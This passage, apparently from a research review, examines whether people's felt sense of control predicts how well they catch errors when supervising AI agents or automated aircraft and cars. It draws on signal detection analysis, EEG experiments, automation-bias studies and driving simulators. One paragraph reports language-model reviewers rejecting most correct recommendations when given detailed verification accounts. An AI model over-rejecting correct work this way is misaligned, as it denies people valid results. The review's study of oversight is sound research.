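d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

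c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that faulty and correct outputs make on her. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which she objects, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means she objects more readily.

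Suppose a reviewer checks 20 faulty and 80 correct outputs while feeling strongly in control, and a similar set while feeling little control. The numbers are again invented:

| | High felt agency | Low felt agency |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 80 | 24 (30%) | 12 (15%) |
| d′ | 0.52 + 0.52 ≈ 1.05 | 0 + 1.04 ≈ 1.04 |
| c | 0 | about 0.52 |
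| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 78 |

The reviewer catches four more errors when she feels in control, but she also rejects 12 more correct outputs. She is no better at telling faulty outputs from correct ones, and she makes fewer correct decisions overall. The change is still worthwhile if missing an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct output. But the company might then get the same benefit by telling reviewers to object more readily, regardless of how in control they feel.

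*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that an interface can shift people's decision criterion without a detectable change in their sensitivity. In the experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI help, some received recommendations based on GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The three designs with recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no help, but accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between designs. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

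A hit in this experiment meant recognising a theme, so a lower criterion made participants more willing to say a theme was present, not to object to the AI. Participants also did not rate their felt agency. With only ten trials in each phase, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift, though its reviewers were language models and may not behave as people do. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how thorough that account was. The models caught over 99% of the errors regardless of the account. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a change that a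 count of caught errors would not show.

The method works less well when hits are already near 100%, as in this example. Hits can then hardly increase, so extra false alarms lower d′ as well as c, and the two effects become hard to separate. A test of felt agency needs faults that reviewers catch only some of the time.

Researchers can estimate both effects in one model. Let F be +½ for a faulty output and −½ for a correct one, and let A be how far the agency rating lies above or below the average. The probability that the reviewer objects is then given by

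z(probability of objecting) = a + bF + gA + hFA

It follows that d′ = b + hA and c = −(a + gA). People who feel more in control object more readily if g is positive, but they tell errors from correct outputs better only if h is positive. Researchers can separate the claim about people from the claim about tasks by splitting A into each person's average rating and how far their rating on a particular task differs from that average. To test the causal claim, they would still need to change the feeling experimentally.

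### Rare errors

Real faults may be much rarer than one in five. Suppose 10 outputs in 1,000 are faulty and the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. When she feels in control, she catches seven faults instead of five but also raises almost 150 more false alarms. A change in criterion that looked reasonable in the laboratory could therefore make the work unmanageable.

Rare faults also make sensitivity hard to measure. A reviewer who sees two faulty outputs can only have a hit rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at both extremes. A common correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of correct items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it for a different detection task. Suppose the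 reviewer also rejects 15 of 98 correct outputs. Her corrected d′ is then about 0.04 if she catches neither fault, 1.01 if she catches one and 1.98 if she catches both, so it still depends almost entirely on one or two decisions.

Even with 20 faults, a real difference of 0.5 between the two d′ values could easily go undetected in a single reviewer's results, because the standard error of that difference is about 0.46 in the worked case. Researchers would need many reviewers or many more faults. But if they plant more faults, reviewers who notice how common they are may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

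With AI agents, it may not even be clear what to count. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that agents produce streams of small actions without clear points at which a person decides. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each reply may be acceptable, even though together they cause harm that becomes visible only later. Signal detection works well when a programmer accepts or rejects a finished change, but it is harder to apply when the fault lies in a pattern of actions and no single action is wrong.

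### Noticing, understanding and correcting

An objection is also only part of dealing with an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task that an overseer can do well only if the relevant information is available and she notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she also needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that works in the situation.

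If the agent's repair to the billing system charges some customers twice, the programmer may notice two identical entries in a log but mistake them for a display problem. Or she may understand what the entries mean but be unable to stop the change because another team controls the release.

A study should therefore record separately how many faults reviewers notice, how many they identify correctly and how many they correct. Chen and colleagues did part of this. When a model rejected a faulty recommendation, they checked whether it had named the requirement that the recommendation violated, and it had in 98% of the catches. Without this check, a reviewer who objects to everything would get credit for catching faults she didn't understand.

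Felt agency might be related to some of these steps and not to others. The programmer who can't stop the release may accurately report very little control. Her low rating would correctly predict that the error goes uncorrected, even though she had found it.

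## How feeling in control could raise or lower attention to errors

A programmer who feels that a fix is her own work may check it more closely, but the same feeling may convince her that the fix is sound, so she skips a test. These effects could cancel out, so a study could find no relation between feeling in control and catching errors even if both are real. Cause and effect may also be reversed, if noticing something odd in the AI agent's output makes her feel less in control. Laboratory experiments bear on all of these possibilities, but most record ratings or brain responses, and few count errors that people had to find for themselves.

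### Attention to the results of one's own actions

People seem to pay less attention to the result of their own action when someone else could have acted instead. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) recorded brain activity from the scalp (EEG) while participants took actions whose outcomes varied in how bad they were. When another person could also have acted, participants reported less agency over the outcome, although it was always obvious who had caused it. They also showed a smaller feedback-related negativity, a brain response that follows news of a result and is usually stronger when the news is bad. The researchers interpreted the smaller response as reduced outcome monitoring, meaning that participants paid less attention to what their action had led to.

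In a follow-up study with brain scans, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), 20 people watched a balloon inflate towards a pin at an unpredictable speed. They lost between 1 and 30 points if they stopped it, with smaller losses the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 points if it burst. They played half of the 60 trials alone. In the other half, they believed that a second player, who was really a computer program, could stop the balloon and spare them any loss. After each trial, they rated their control over the number of points lost from 1 to 8.

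In trials where participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control 0.54 points lower when the other player was present (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95), after adjusting for points lost. The brain scans were weaker evidence that monitoring changed. Visual areas responded more to the result when participants played alone, which suggests closer attention, but the researchers did not find the stronger prefrontal response they had also predicted. Participants also did not play worse when they felt less in control. They let an average of 6.0 balloons burst with a second player and 10.2 without, although the second player stopped some that might otherwise have burst.

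Felt agency and attention could fall together without one causing the other. Beyer and colleagues think that working out what the other player will do makes it harder to decide when to act, and that this difficulty lowers both. They compare it to doing a second task at the same time. If so, a programmer wondering what her agent will do next might feel less in control and also check the result less carefully. In *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues found that felt agency also fell when people did a similar balloon task with a small robot called Cozmo.

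Experiments on choice avoid the distraction of a second player. *Control and Consequence* (Giersiepen, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports two EEG studies in which people showed stronger brain responses to feedback when they had chosen freely. The increase appeared after both good and bad feedback, so enjoyment of success alone does not explain it. The second study traced the increase to the value people place on choosing for themselves rather than to how useful the outcomes were. A choice might therefore draw a supervisor's attention to a result even when the choice makes little practical difference. This gives some support to the idea that people stay attentive when they make the decision themselves, although the participants received clear feedback and did not have to search for a fault.

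Caspar and colleagues have studied the effect of orders, which take away choice, in experiments where one participant can give another an electric shock. In *Only giving orders?*, participants judged the interval between their action and its outcome to be longer when they followed an order than when they chose freely. They also judged it longer when the action produced a shock. The orders came from another participant, so the effect did not depend on an experimenter's authority. However, these time estimates have all the problems of intentional binding as a measure of felt agency.

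A related experiment, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, also measured how the brain processed the outcome, using the auditory N1, an early brain response to a tone. It compared junior cadets, senior cadets and privates when they acted freely and when they followed orders. The N1 is hard to interpret here because attention affects it, and so can education, which differed between the senior cadets and the privates. A smaller N1 could also count as evidence of either less agency or more, because psychologists who study obedience may take it as weaker processing of the outcome, while those who study sensory attenuation take it as a sign that the person caused the tone.

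Ratings of responsibility also suggest that people are less involved in a result they did not choose. In the gambling experiment by El Zein and colleagues, participants took more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones when they had made or shared the choice (standardised effects from 0.61 to 0.82). When they had no choice, the difference was smaller and not significant (0.27). However, these ratings reflect how people claim credit and are weak evidence of how closely they looked at the outcome.

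### Accountability and missed errors

Studies of automation have counted missed errors, but they varied accountability, which means whether people expected to answer to someone for their performance. Accountability is different from felt agency. The programmer may have to answer for a faulty release even if she feels the agent did all the work, and she may feel fully in control of a private project that nobody will ask her about.

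People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not announce it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events on the gauges and map and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18.

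The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. They still gave more correct responses overall with the aid (88.7 out of 100) than without it (83.7). An organisation that looked only at total performance would have concluded that the aid was an improvement and missed the errors it caused.

Accountability seems to reduce automation errors, at least among students. A university thesis by Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability improves performance. In that experiment, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who did not. Accountability for something else, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit.

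In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same approach with professional pilots of highly automated aircraft, but making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. When the researchers later reexamined the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This finding is unusually relevant because it links a feeling to both checking and errors. But it comes from an after-the-fact comparison of different pilots, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and double-check.

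### Confidence and checking

Feeling in control might instead make people check less because they expect to find nothing. Suppose the programmer checks a piece of work whenever

pL > k

where p is how likely she thinks a fault is, L is what missing it would cost her, and k is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check would find the fault.) If a check takes 5 minutes, a missed fault would cost her 100 and she thinks there is a 6% chance of one, then checking saves her 6 minutes on average and is worth doing. If feeling in control lowers her estimate to 3%, she will skip the check.

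But feeling like the author of the work could also make a fault bother her more. If it bothers her twice as much, L rises to the equivalent of 200 minutes, pL is 6 again and she goes back to checking. If the check took 1 minute, she would do it in all three cases, and if it took 10, she would never do it. The feeling therefore affects whether she checks only when the time a check takes is close to its expected benefit. This may be one reason to expect results to differ between workplaces, even if the psychology is the same.

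People can also stop checking without being very confident. Students in Skitka's experiment estimated afterwards that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They still missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce. Since they underestimated the aid, too much trust in its reliability can hardly explain this. They may have found it too much effort to watch the gauges while steering, or may simply have waited for the aid to tell them.

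Very few experiments vary how much control people feel and also measure how much they check. Missed errors and confidence are poor substitutes for measuring checking directly, because people can check and still miss an error, or feel confident and still check.

Experimenters could directly test how feeling in control affects checking by showing two groups of programmers the same two plans for a repair. One group would choose a plan, and the other would be assigned one at random. Both groups would then review the same finished code with planted defects, while the experimenters recorded which files they opened, which tests they ran and how long they looked before approving. If choosing a plan made programmers feel more in control and check less, that would support the worry about false confidence. Both groups would need to see both plans, because otherwise the programmers who chose would also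 know more about the repair.

### Why a drop in felt agency has two meanings

The explanations so far assume that feeling in control comes before checking for errors. According to the comparator account, people feel less in control when a result differs from what they predicted, so noticing an error can also lower the feeling. Giersiepen gives the example of a vending machine that dispenses the wrong product.

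*Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (Constant, Salomon and Filevich, 2022) measured how short delays affect people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action. Participants moved an index finger out of sight and watched a virtual hand on a screen copy the movement, either at once or after 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds. They rated their agency from 1 to 6. In bright light, a delay of 200 milliseconds lowered the rating by about 2 points, as estimated from the fitted line. Of the 40 participants in the analysis, 37 gave lower ratings at longer delays.

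Felt agency is very hard to use as a live monitor because a supervisor's rating may fall for different reasons. If she has stopped following the work, a colleague should take over. But her rating may also fall because she has just seen the agent do something wrong, and then she should stay in charge of it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in 100 approvals a reviewer notices something wrong in 10, loses track of the work in another 10, and follows the remaining 80 without incident. Her felt agency drops in 8 of the 10 cases where she notices a problem, 8 of the 10 where she loses track, and 4 of the other 80, for a total of 20 drops. An alarm that responded to every drop would catch 8 of the 10 lapses, but it would also go off 12 times when she had not lapsed, and 8 of those false alarms would interrupt her while she was dealing with a problem.

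The two meanings would also distort research. Drops in feeling in control would be associated with missed errors when people lose track, and with caught errors when they notice a problem. The overall correlation could therefore be near zero even though the feeling responded strongly in both cases. A rating given before the inspection avoids drops caused by noticing a problem, but it misses any change during the inspection.

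The timing of a drop in feeling in control might help show whether a reviewer is losing interest or has seen a mistake. A reviewer who is losing interest would probably feel less in control gradually, over many approvals. One who sees a mistake would probably feel the change suddenly, after a particular output, and then open a file or reread a message. A gradual decline could also come from a correct impression that the agent is taking on more of the work. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions with people supervising AI agents.

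A steady rating of control doesn't guarantee that a reviewer has caught every error either. If she overlooks a silent defect, she sees nothing that contradicts her expectations, so she has no reason to feel less in control. The comparator can lower her rating only when she sees a mismatch, and by then she has already noticed that something is wrong.

### Whether people know how accurate their feeling is

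Agency ratings would still be useful if people lowered them whenever they had poor evidence about their control, such as when a reviewer had skimmed a long log and did not really know what the agent had done. Constant and colleagues tested whether the ratings reflect the quality of people's evidence by also showing the virtual hand in dim light, which made its delay harder to judge.

The researchers compared two models. In the first-order model, a rating depends only on how large the mismatch seemed, while in the second-order model it also depends on how reliable that impression is. The second-order rating is in effect the person's estimate of the probability that she is right about her control. Suppose the hand seems to lag by 100 milliseconds more than she would accept as her own movement, and all delays were equally likely beforehand. If her impressions are typically off by 100 milliseconds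 (one standard deviation), the chance that the true lag is over her limit is about 84%. If they are typically off by 200 milliseconds, it is about 69%. Dim light makes her impressions less reliable, so a second-order rating should be less extreme in dim light even when the hand seems to lag by the same amount.

Ratings were indeed less extreme in dim light, where a 200-millisecond delay lowered them by about 1.2 points instead of 2. But the first-order model could also explain this if participants compared dim trials only with other dim trials, using 6 for the most control they had felt in that light. When the researchers fitted both models to the whole pattern of ratings, the first-order model did better for 38 of the 40 participants, so people apparently rated their control without estimating how reliable their impression of it was.

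The same people could make such an estimate when the question called for it. In a separate task, they made two finger movements, said which one they had felt more agency over, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 0.58 points in bright light and 0.34 in dim light. The second-order model fitted their confidence better overall, but it was the better fit for only 24 of the 40 individuals. The first-order model was better for 13, and the comparison was undecided for 3. If this carries over to oversight, it would be better to ask reviewers "How sure are you that you understood what the agent did?" than "How much in control did you feel?"

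This finding may not carry over to overseeing AI. The comparison of models was exploratory, and the researchers acknowledge that the obvious change in lighting may have encouraged participants to treat the two conditions separately. Judging a delay of a tenth of a second in one's own finger is also very different from judging a change to a billing system.

People's bodies may register a loss of control that they don't report. The two experiments in *The Body Knows Better* (2025) again had people, 60 in total, move a hand while watching a virtual one that was sometimes late. They judged whether the two movements matched. A machine-learning model using only data on the real hand's movements identified mismatches more accurately than the participants did, and the preregistered second experiment confirmed this. Participants had evidently adjusted their movements to mismatches they didn't report.

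This suggests that a monitor might do better using behaviour than ratings, but the evidence comes from a task where the hand reacts directly to the conflict. Someone who reads an agent's finished code makes no movement that a hidden defect could disturb. Pauses, scrolling or returning to an earlier line might indicate doubt, but researchers would have to test that separately.

### Brain responses to one's own errors and a machine's

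The error-related negativity is a brain response that appears about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake, and its size depends partly on whom or what the person blames. Hoogeveen, Schjoedt and van Elk gave participants sham electrical brain stimulation and told them it would improve or impair their performance. Those who expected impairment wrongly blamed the device for their own errors, and a greater loss of felt agency was associated with a smaller error response.

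This is some of the most direct evidence that people who feel less responsible for a mistake also react to it less. Expecting improvement instead made the error response larger, possibly because errors are more surprising to people who expect to do well. If so, confidence could discourage people overseeing AI from looking for errors but make them react more strongly to the ones they see.

Brain responses can also show whether a person takes an error to be her own. Gomez-Andres, Cerda-Company and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding agency attribution using single trial error-related brain potentials*, had 23 people press a button with the left or right hand while a screen hid their hands and showed photographed ones making the same movements. In 10% of trials in the main blocks, the wrong photographed hand moved. A computer model could distinguish participants' own errors from these imposed ones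 using the EEG recording from a single trial. Their own errors produced the early negativity, while imposed errors produced a later response around 600 milliseconds.

Such a signal might one day help separate the two meanings of a drop in felt agency, because someone who has lost track of the work should not show a response to an error she has not seen. No standard signal exists yet. Charalampaki and colleagues note that the brain responses linked to agency differ substantially between studies in when and where they appear, which they find unsurprising because the studies used different tasks and measures of agency.

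Whether people react to a machine's errors seems to depend a good deal on what is at stake for them. Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, scanned 24 people who took turns playing notes with a partner. Participants believed the partner was another person in some blocks and a computer in others, but the same software always produced the partner's notes. Participants lost a point for the partner's wrong notes when the two had to complete a melody together, but not when they played separately.

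The shared goal increased monitoring of both partners' errors. With either partner, participants' adjustments after an error were associated with activity in brain areas involved in controlling action in advance. The experiment did not measure felt agency. Participants had a reason to care about the machine's errors even though they could not prevent them, which suggests that stakes alone may be enough to keep people attentive.

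The partner played a wrong note in half of the trials, and participants always knew which note was right. An AI agent's mistakes may be much rarer, and a reviewer often has no correct version to compare the agent's work with. The brain can react within a fraction of a second to a wrong note or the wrong hand, but a programmer who has not looked at the line of code that causes a duplicate charge will not react to the error this way.

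## Evidence from supervising automated aircraft and cars

People supervised automated aircraft and cars long before they supervised AI agents, and many experiments have tested what supervisors do when the automation fails. Fewer experiments have measured how much in control people feel while a machine flies or drives. Some researchers suspect that people recover badly from failures partly because they have lost the feeling of control. Testing this requires measuring the feeling and the recovery in the same experiment, which researchers have rarely done.

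### Recovering when the automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran a well-known experiment on how people recover when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that recommends a choice. The researchers varied how much of the decision the program took over, from none to all of it. At the levels in between, participants could accept or veto a recommendation. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide without it.

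After the failure, participants took longer to decide and understood the situation less well if the program had been making all the decisions than if they had been working by hand. Both problems were milder at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who watch a program decide don't work through the information as they would to decide for themselves.

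Decision time measures how quickly people recover once they have to act, but not whether they would have caught a bad recommendation while the program was still running. The explanation also concerns how people handle information, and the experiment did not test whether felt agency was involved.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the automation did more, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But people performed worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of the situation. These problems were most likely to appear when the automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them.

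People's feeling of control falls at the same point. In the aircraft experiment by Berberian and colleagues, participants rated their control lower once the autopilot chose the heading. That doesn't show that losing the feeling of control causes the poor recovery, because skill and awareness can decline at the same time.

Better automation can make people worse at handling its failures. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues with three versions of an automatic emergency brake. One missed half of the potential collisions, one detected them all, and one was oversensitive and raised false alarms. Drivers with the brake that missed half were the most engaged and finished the course without a collision. Many drivers with the other two versions crashed because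 they didn't respond in time to a danger that the system had not detected. Drivers with the brake that missed half may also have felt more in control, but engagement is not the same as felt agency, and they could have stayed alert simply because they had seen the brake fail.

### What it means for felt agency to be the cause

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari et al., 2022), a review, calls felt agency a "potential mediator" of the out-of-the-loop problem, meaning that automation may make people worse at detecting failures and taking over by lowering their felt agency. Its evidence includes a study in which drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control than when managing the speed themselves. Lower felt agency might explain the delay, but cruise control also lets drivers move their foot away from the pedals, which could itself slow braking.

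Suppose an interface either shows a message about the system's next action (M = 1) or doesn't (M = 0). Let A be felt agency and P the number of faults people catch out of 100. A simple model is

A = a₀ + aM

P = p₀ + c′M + bA

The message raises P by c′ + ab in total. The effect through felt agency is ab, and c′ is the effect the message has on P in other ways, such as by giving people useful information.

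If the message raises felt agency by one point and people catch 10 more faults, the feeling could account for the whole gain (b = 10, c′ = 0) or none of it (b = 0, c′ = 10). The average results would be the same in both cases. Researchers can begin to distinguish them by checking whether, among people who saw the same message, those who felt more in control caught more faults. Differences in skill could also produce that link, so a firmer test would need to change the feeling without changing the information.

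### Messages from an automated pilot

In two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, Le Goff and colleagues varied messages telling people what the system was about to do. The messages improved both people's acceptance of the system and their performance. The abstract does not define performance, mention any errors by the automation or report a mediation test.

Whether better performance means better oversight depends on how performance is defined. Suppose a system is right 95 times out of 100, and performance is the share of its actions that the supervisor correctly accepts or rejects. A supervisor who accepts everything scores 95% but catches none of the five errors. Messages that made people more willing to accept the system's actions could therefore raise their scores while making them worse at oversight. Alternatively, the messages could have improved oversight, because a supervisor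 who knows the system's next action has time to compare it with what she would have done.

The review by Pagliari and colleagues describes the result more strongly than the study's abstract does. They write that the messages improved the user's sense of control, and that the experiments showed that a weaker sense of agency directly affects acceptance. The abstract reports benefits for acceptance and performance, but concludes only that the approach could help maintain a strong sense of control. Pagliari and colleagues also propose that explanations raise felt agency, which in turn raises acceptance. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show whether people who feel more in control catch more errors.

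Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found that people trusted an artificial agent more, and gave it more control, when it shared its intentions. But trust and acceptance seemed unrelated to how well the person and the agent performed as a team. The study measured acceptance by how much control people gave the agent, so higher acceptance is hardly a sign of closer supervision.

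### When a system shows how confident it is

Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, tested a different kind of information, an automated system's confidence in the direction to take. Participants had to avoid obstacles with the help of the system, which either displayed its confidence or hid it. They could choose which way to go in some conditions but not in others.

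Participants felt more agency when the system displayed its confidence. They also felt more agency when automation reduced the effort of deciding, the opposite of the aircraft experiment's result. In both cases, they were also more confident in their decisions and performed better. This may be because people tend to feel more agency over easy choices, even when a machine has made them easy.

Performance in an obstacle task presumably means getting past the obstacles, so participants could do better by following the system if it usually picked a good direction. The abstract does not mention system errors or error detection. The researchers tested whether a stronger feeling of agency went with greater confidence in the decision and with acceptance of the system, but neither measures whether people notice a wrong direction.

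Participants also reported putting fewer resources into the task when the system displayed its confidence, so they felt more in control while apparently trying less hard. A control rating alone would not show whether this helps or harms their supervision. A supervisor could sensibly save her effort for cases where the displayed confidence is low, but she would then be less attentive when the system was wrong despite displaying high confidence.

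To test whether feeling in control predicts how well people catch errors, researchers would need to use a system that sometimes makes them. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* is a step toward this because it examines how a system's reliability affects both. An unreliable system gives people errors to catch, but their control ratings may fall only after they notice the errors.

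### Drivers who had help with braking

In 2021, Wen and colleagues measured felt agency and driving performance in the same people. Nineteen young men with Japanese driving licences drove at about 60 km/h in a simulator. In each trial, another car overtook them, cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed to 28.8 km/h in the high-risk trials or 46.8 km/h in the low-risk ones. Oncoming traffic prevented them from steering around it, so they had to brake. They then had to follow the car at a steady speed and distance.

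In half of the 40 trials, the simulator began braking 100 milliseconds after the car ahead slowed down. Drivers took about 700 milliseconds to reach the brake pedal. The automatic braking lasted up to four seconds and stopped whenever the driver's car was slower than the one ahead. It worked whether or not the driver pressed the pedal, and nobody had told the drivers about it. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had had over the speed and how well they had driven.

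| | Effect of the braking help | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Rated control over the speed | No significant difference | F(1,18) = 0.02 |
| Rated driving performance | Higher | F(1,18) = 5.9 |
| Steadiness of speed afterwards | Better | F(1,18) = 18.2 |
| Steadiness of distance afterwards | No significant difference | F(1,18) = 2.6 |

Wen and colleagues consider this a success because drivers performed better without feeling less in control. Average control ratings stayed above 5.1 in every condition. The result rules out a large loss of felt control, but with only 19 drivers, average ratings could still have risen or fallen by up to about half the standard deviation of the effect across drivers.

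The same result counts against using felt agency as a predictor. Speed became clearly steadier, but the control ratings did not reflect this improvement or who was braking. People could feel in control of something that the machine was partly doing for them, as participants did when Ueda and colleagues gave them hidden joystick help.

Some of the improvement in speed may also have come from the simulator rather than the drivers. Wen and colleagues measured steadiness from four seconds after the other car slowed down, after the help had ended. By then the simulator had smoothly slowed the assisted cars to about the right speed, so the drivers had less to correct. The researchers also link the steadier speeds to the smoother braking.

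Nobody crashed in any condition, so the experiment can't show whether the help prevented accidents. A rough calculation suggests that drivers had a comfortable margin with or without it. In the high-risk trials, the driver was closing on the other car at 31.2 km/h, or about 8.7 metres per second. If he began braking after 0.7 seconds, as hard as the simulator did, he would use up about 14 of the 30 metres before the two speeds matched. The help reduced this to about 8 metres.

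The experiment also gave drivers no automation errors to find. The danger was impossible to miss, and the simulator always braked when it should. Wen and colleagues deliberately left out conditions in which the system acted against the driver's intention, because earlier research had shown that such conflict lowers felt agency. But a driver supervising an automated car needs to notice those cases. The researchers conclude that drivers still felt in control because the system shared their intention. Without a conflicting system for comparison, the feeling could equally have lasted because the help was brief or because drivers did not recognise it as help. The researchers acknowledge that drivers may not have noticed the help, although the higher performance ratings suggest that they sensed some difference in how the car moved.

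### Looking for felt agency in brain activity

Drivers can't answer a questionnaire every few seconds, so the same Tokyo laboratory looked for a brain signal that could replace the rating. It chose alpha-band power, the strength of brain rhythms at 8 to 13 cycles per second. Earlier laboratory studies had found weaker alpha rhythms over certain parts of the brain when people felt more in control.

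In Yun, Wen and colleagues' *Investigating the Relationship between Assisted Driver's SoA and EEG*, ten volunteers tried to keep a simulated car in the middle of its lane at a fixed 60 km/h. Either they steered alone, a program corrected them when they strayed, or a program did all the steering however they turned the wheel. The experimenters told them that their steering might sometimes not work well, but not which condition they were in. After each trial, the volunteers rated their sense of agency over the steering from 1 to 7.

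On average, participants felt less agency with either kind of automation. But five of the ten rated their agency about as high with the fully automated car as when they steered themselves, even though turning the wheel had no effect. Yun and colleagues think these participants probably did not notice that the program had taken over. The tendency to give similar ratings was especially clear in the two participants without a driving licence. The car stayed in its lane, and they may have judged their control by that.

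This is a failure for a measure meant to warn of poor supervision. If the program had begun to drift, these participants would have had to discover both the drift and that the wheel did nothing. The experiment did not include such a fault, so it did not show whether they would have reacted later than the participants who noticed the automation.

In the eight participants with usable brain recordings, average alpha power did not differ significantly between conditions and showed no direct correlation with felt agency. Six of the eight showed significant differences individually, but the pattern varied between them. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest average effect. Still, a monitor that has to work for any driver would need a more consistent signal.

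*Investigating the relationship between driver's sense of agency and EEG*, a smaller pilot experiment from the laboratory, analysed brain recordings from just one participant and found no significant differences. Its subtitle is worded more confidently, stating that the rhythm is more suppressed when felt agency is higher. Ratings from five men averaged 5.07 when they steered normally, 3.79 with automated steering and 3.31 when the car responded 300 milliseconds late. Only the drop with the delay was significant. One man without a licence gave the same average rating, 4.33, whether he or the program was steering.

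Alpha rhythms also respond to things other than felt agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* notes that they weaken when people prepare a movement or direct their attention, and Yun and colleagues add that they vary with task difficulty. A driver who has stopped steering moves less, has an easier task and may pay less attention. A change in her alpha rhythm might therefore help predict missed hazards even if it had nothing to do with felt agency, but researchers would have to test this directly.

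### Taking over a car that drives itself

SAE International, an engineering society, classifies automated driving in levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in whenever necessary. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when the car signals her to. The difference matters for oversight because a Level 2 driver has to notice a failure herself.

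*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* argues that drivers who don't feel agency over a Level 2 car may treat it as if it were Level 3. Felt agency could plausibly affect safety in this way, since such a driver would wait for a warning that the car is not designed to give. The argument rests partly on a study by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but some drivers still failed to stop the car from hitting an object ahead.

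The review concludes that engagement is mainly a matter of what drivers are thinking. The title of the study by Victor and colleagues gives a more specific explanation, that the drivers had wrong expectations about the automation. A driver who sees an obstacle and expects the car to avoid it has no reason to brake, regardless of how much control she feels. Asking her whether the car will stop might therefore predict her reaction better than asking how much in control she feels.

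Research on felt agency in Level 3 cars has only recently begun to examine handovers. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (published online in July 2026) uses a simulator study with 33 participants to examine how transfers of control affect drivers' felt agency, perceived danger, trust in the car and agreement with its decisions to hand over control. Of these measures, agreement is the closest to oversight, because a good supervisor should object to a badly timed handover. But agreement is informative only if the researchers also know which handovers were bad, since a driver who agrees with all of them may be trusting a good system or overlooking the faults of a poor one.

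The clearest evidence on detection comes from an experiment that reported no measure of felt agency. Gallouin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving*, had 40 people ride in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 90 km/h. Each drive lasted a few minutes and ended in an emergency that the person had to handle, by braking or changing lanes, with 4.2 seconds available on average. Everyone completed four drives in each of four conditions:

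| What the driver was doing | Warning to take over | Collisions | Approximate share of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | No | 48 | 30% |
| Watching the road | Yes | 24 | 15% |
| Playing a word game on a tablet | Yes | 27 | 17% |
| Reclining with eyes closed | Yes | 40 | 25% |

Drivers who watched the road and got no warning crashed most often, even more than those who had been lying back with their eyes closed. The researchers suggest that drivers neglect supervision. They report statistical tests for reaction times but not for collisions, so small differences such as 24 against 27 collisions mean little. The difference between 48 and 24 is much larger, and it comes from the same people doing the same kind of drive.

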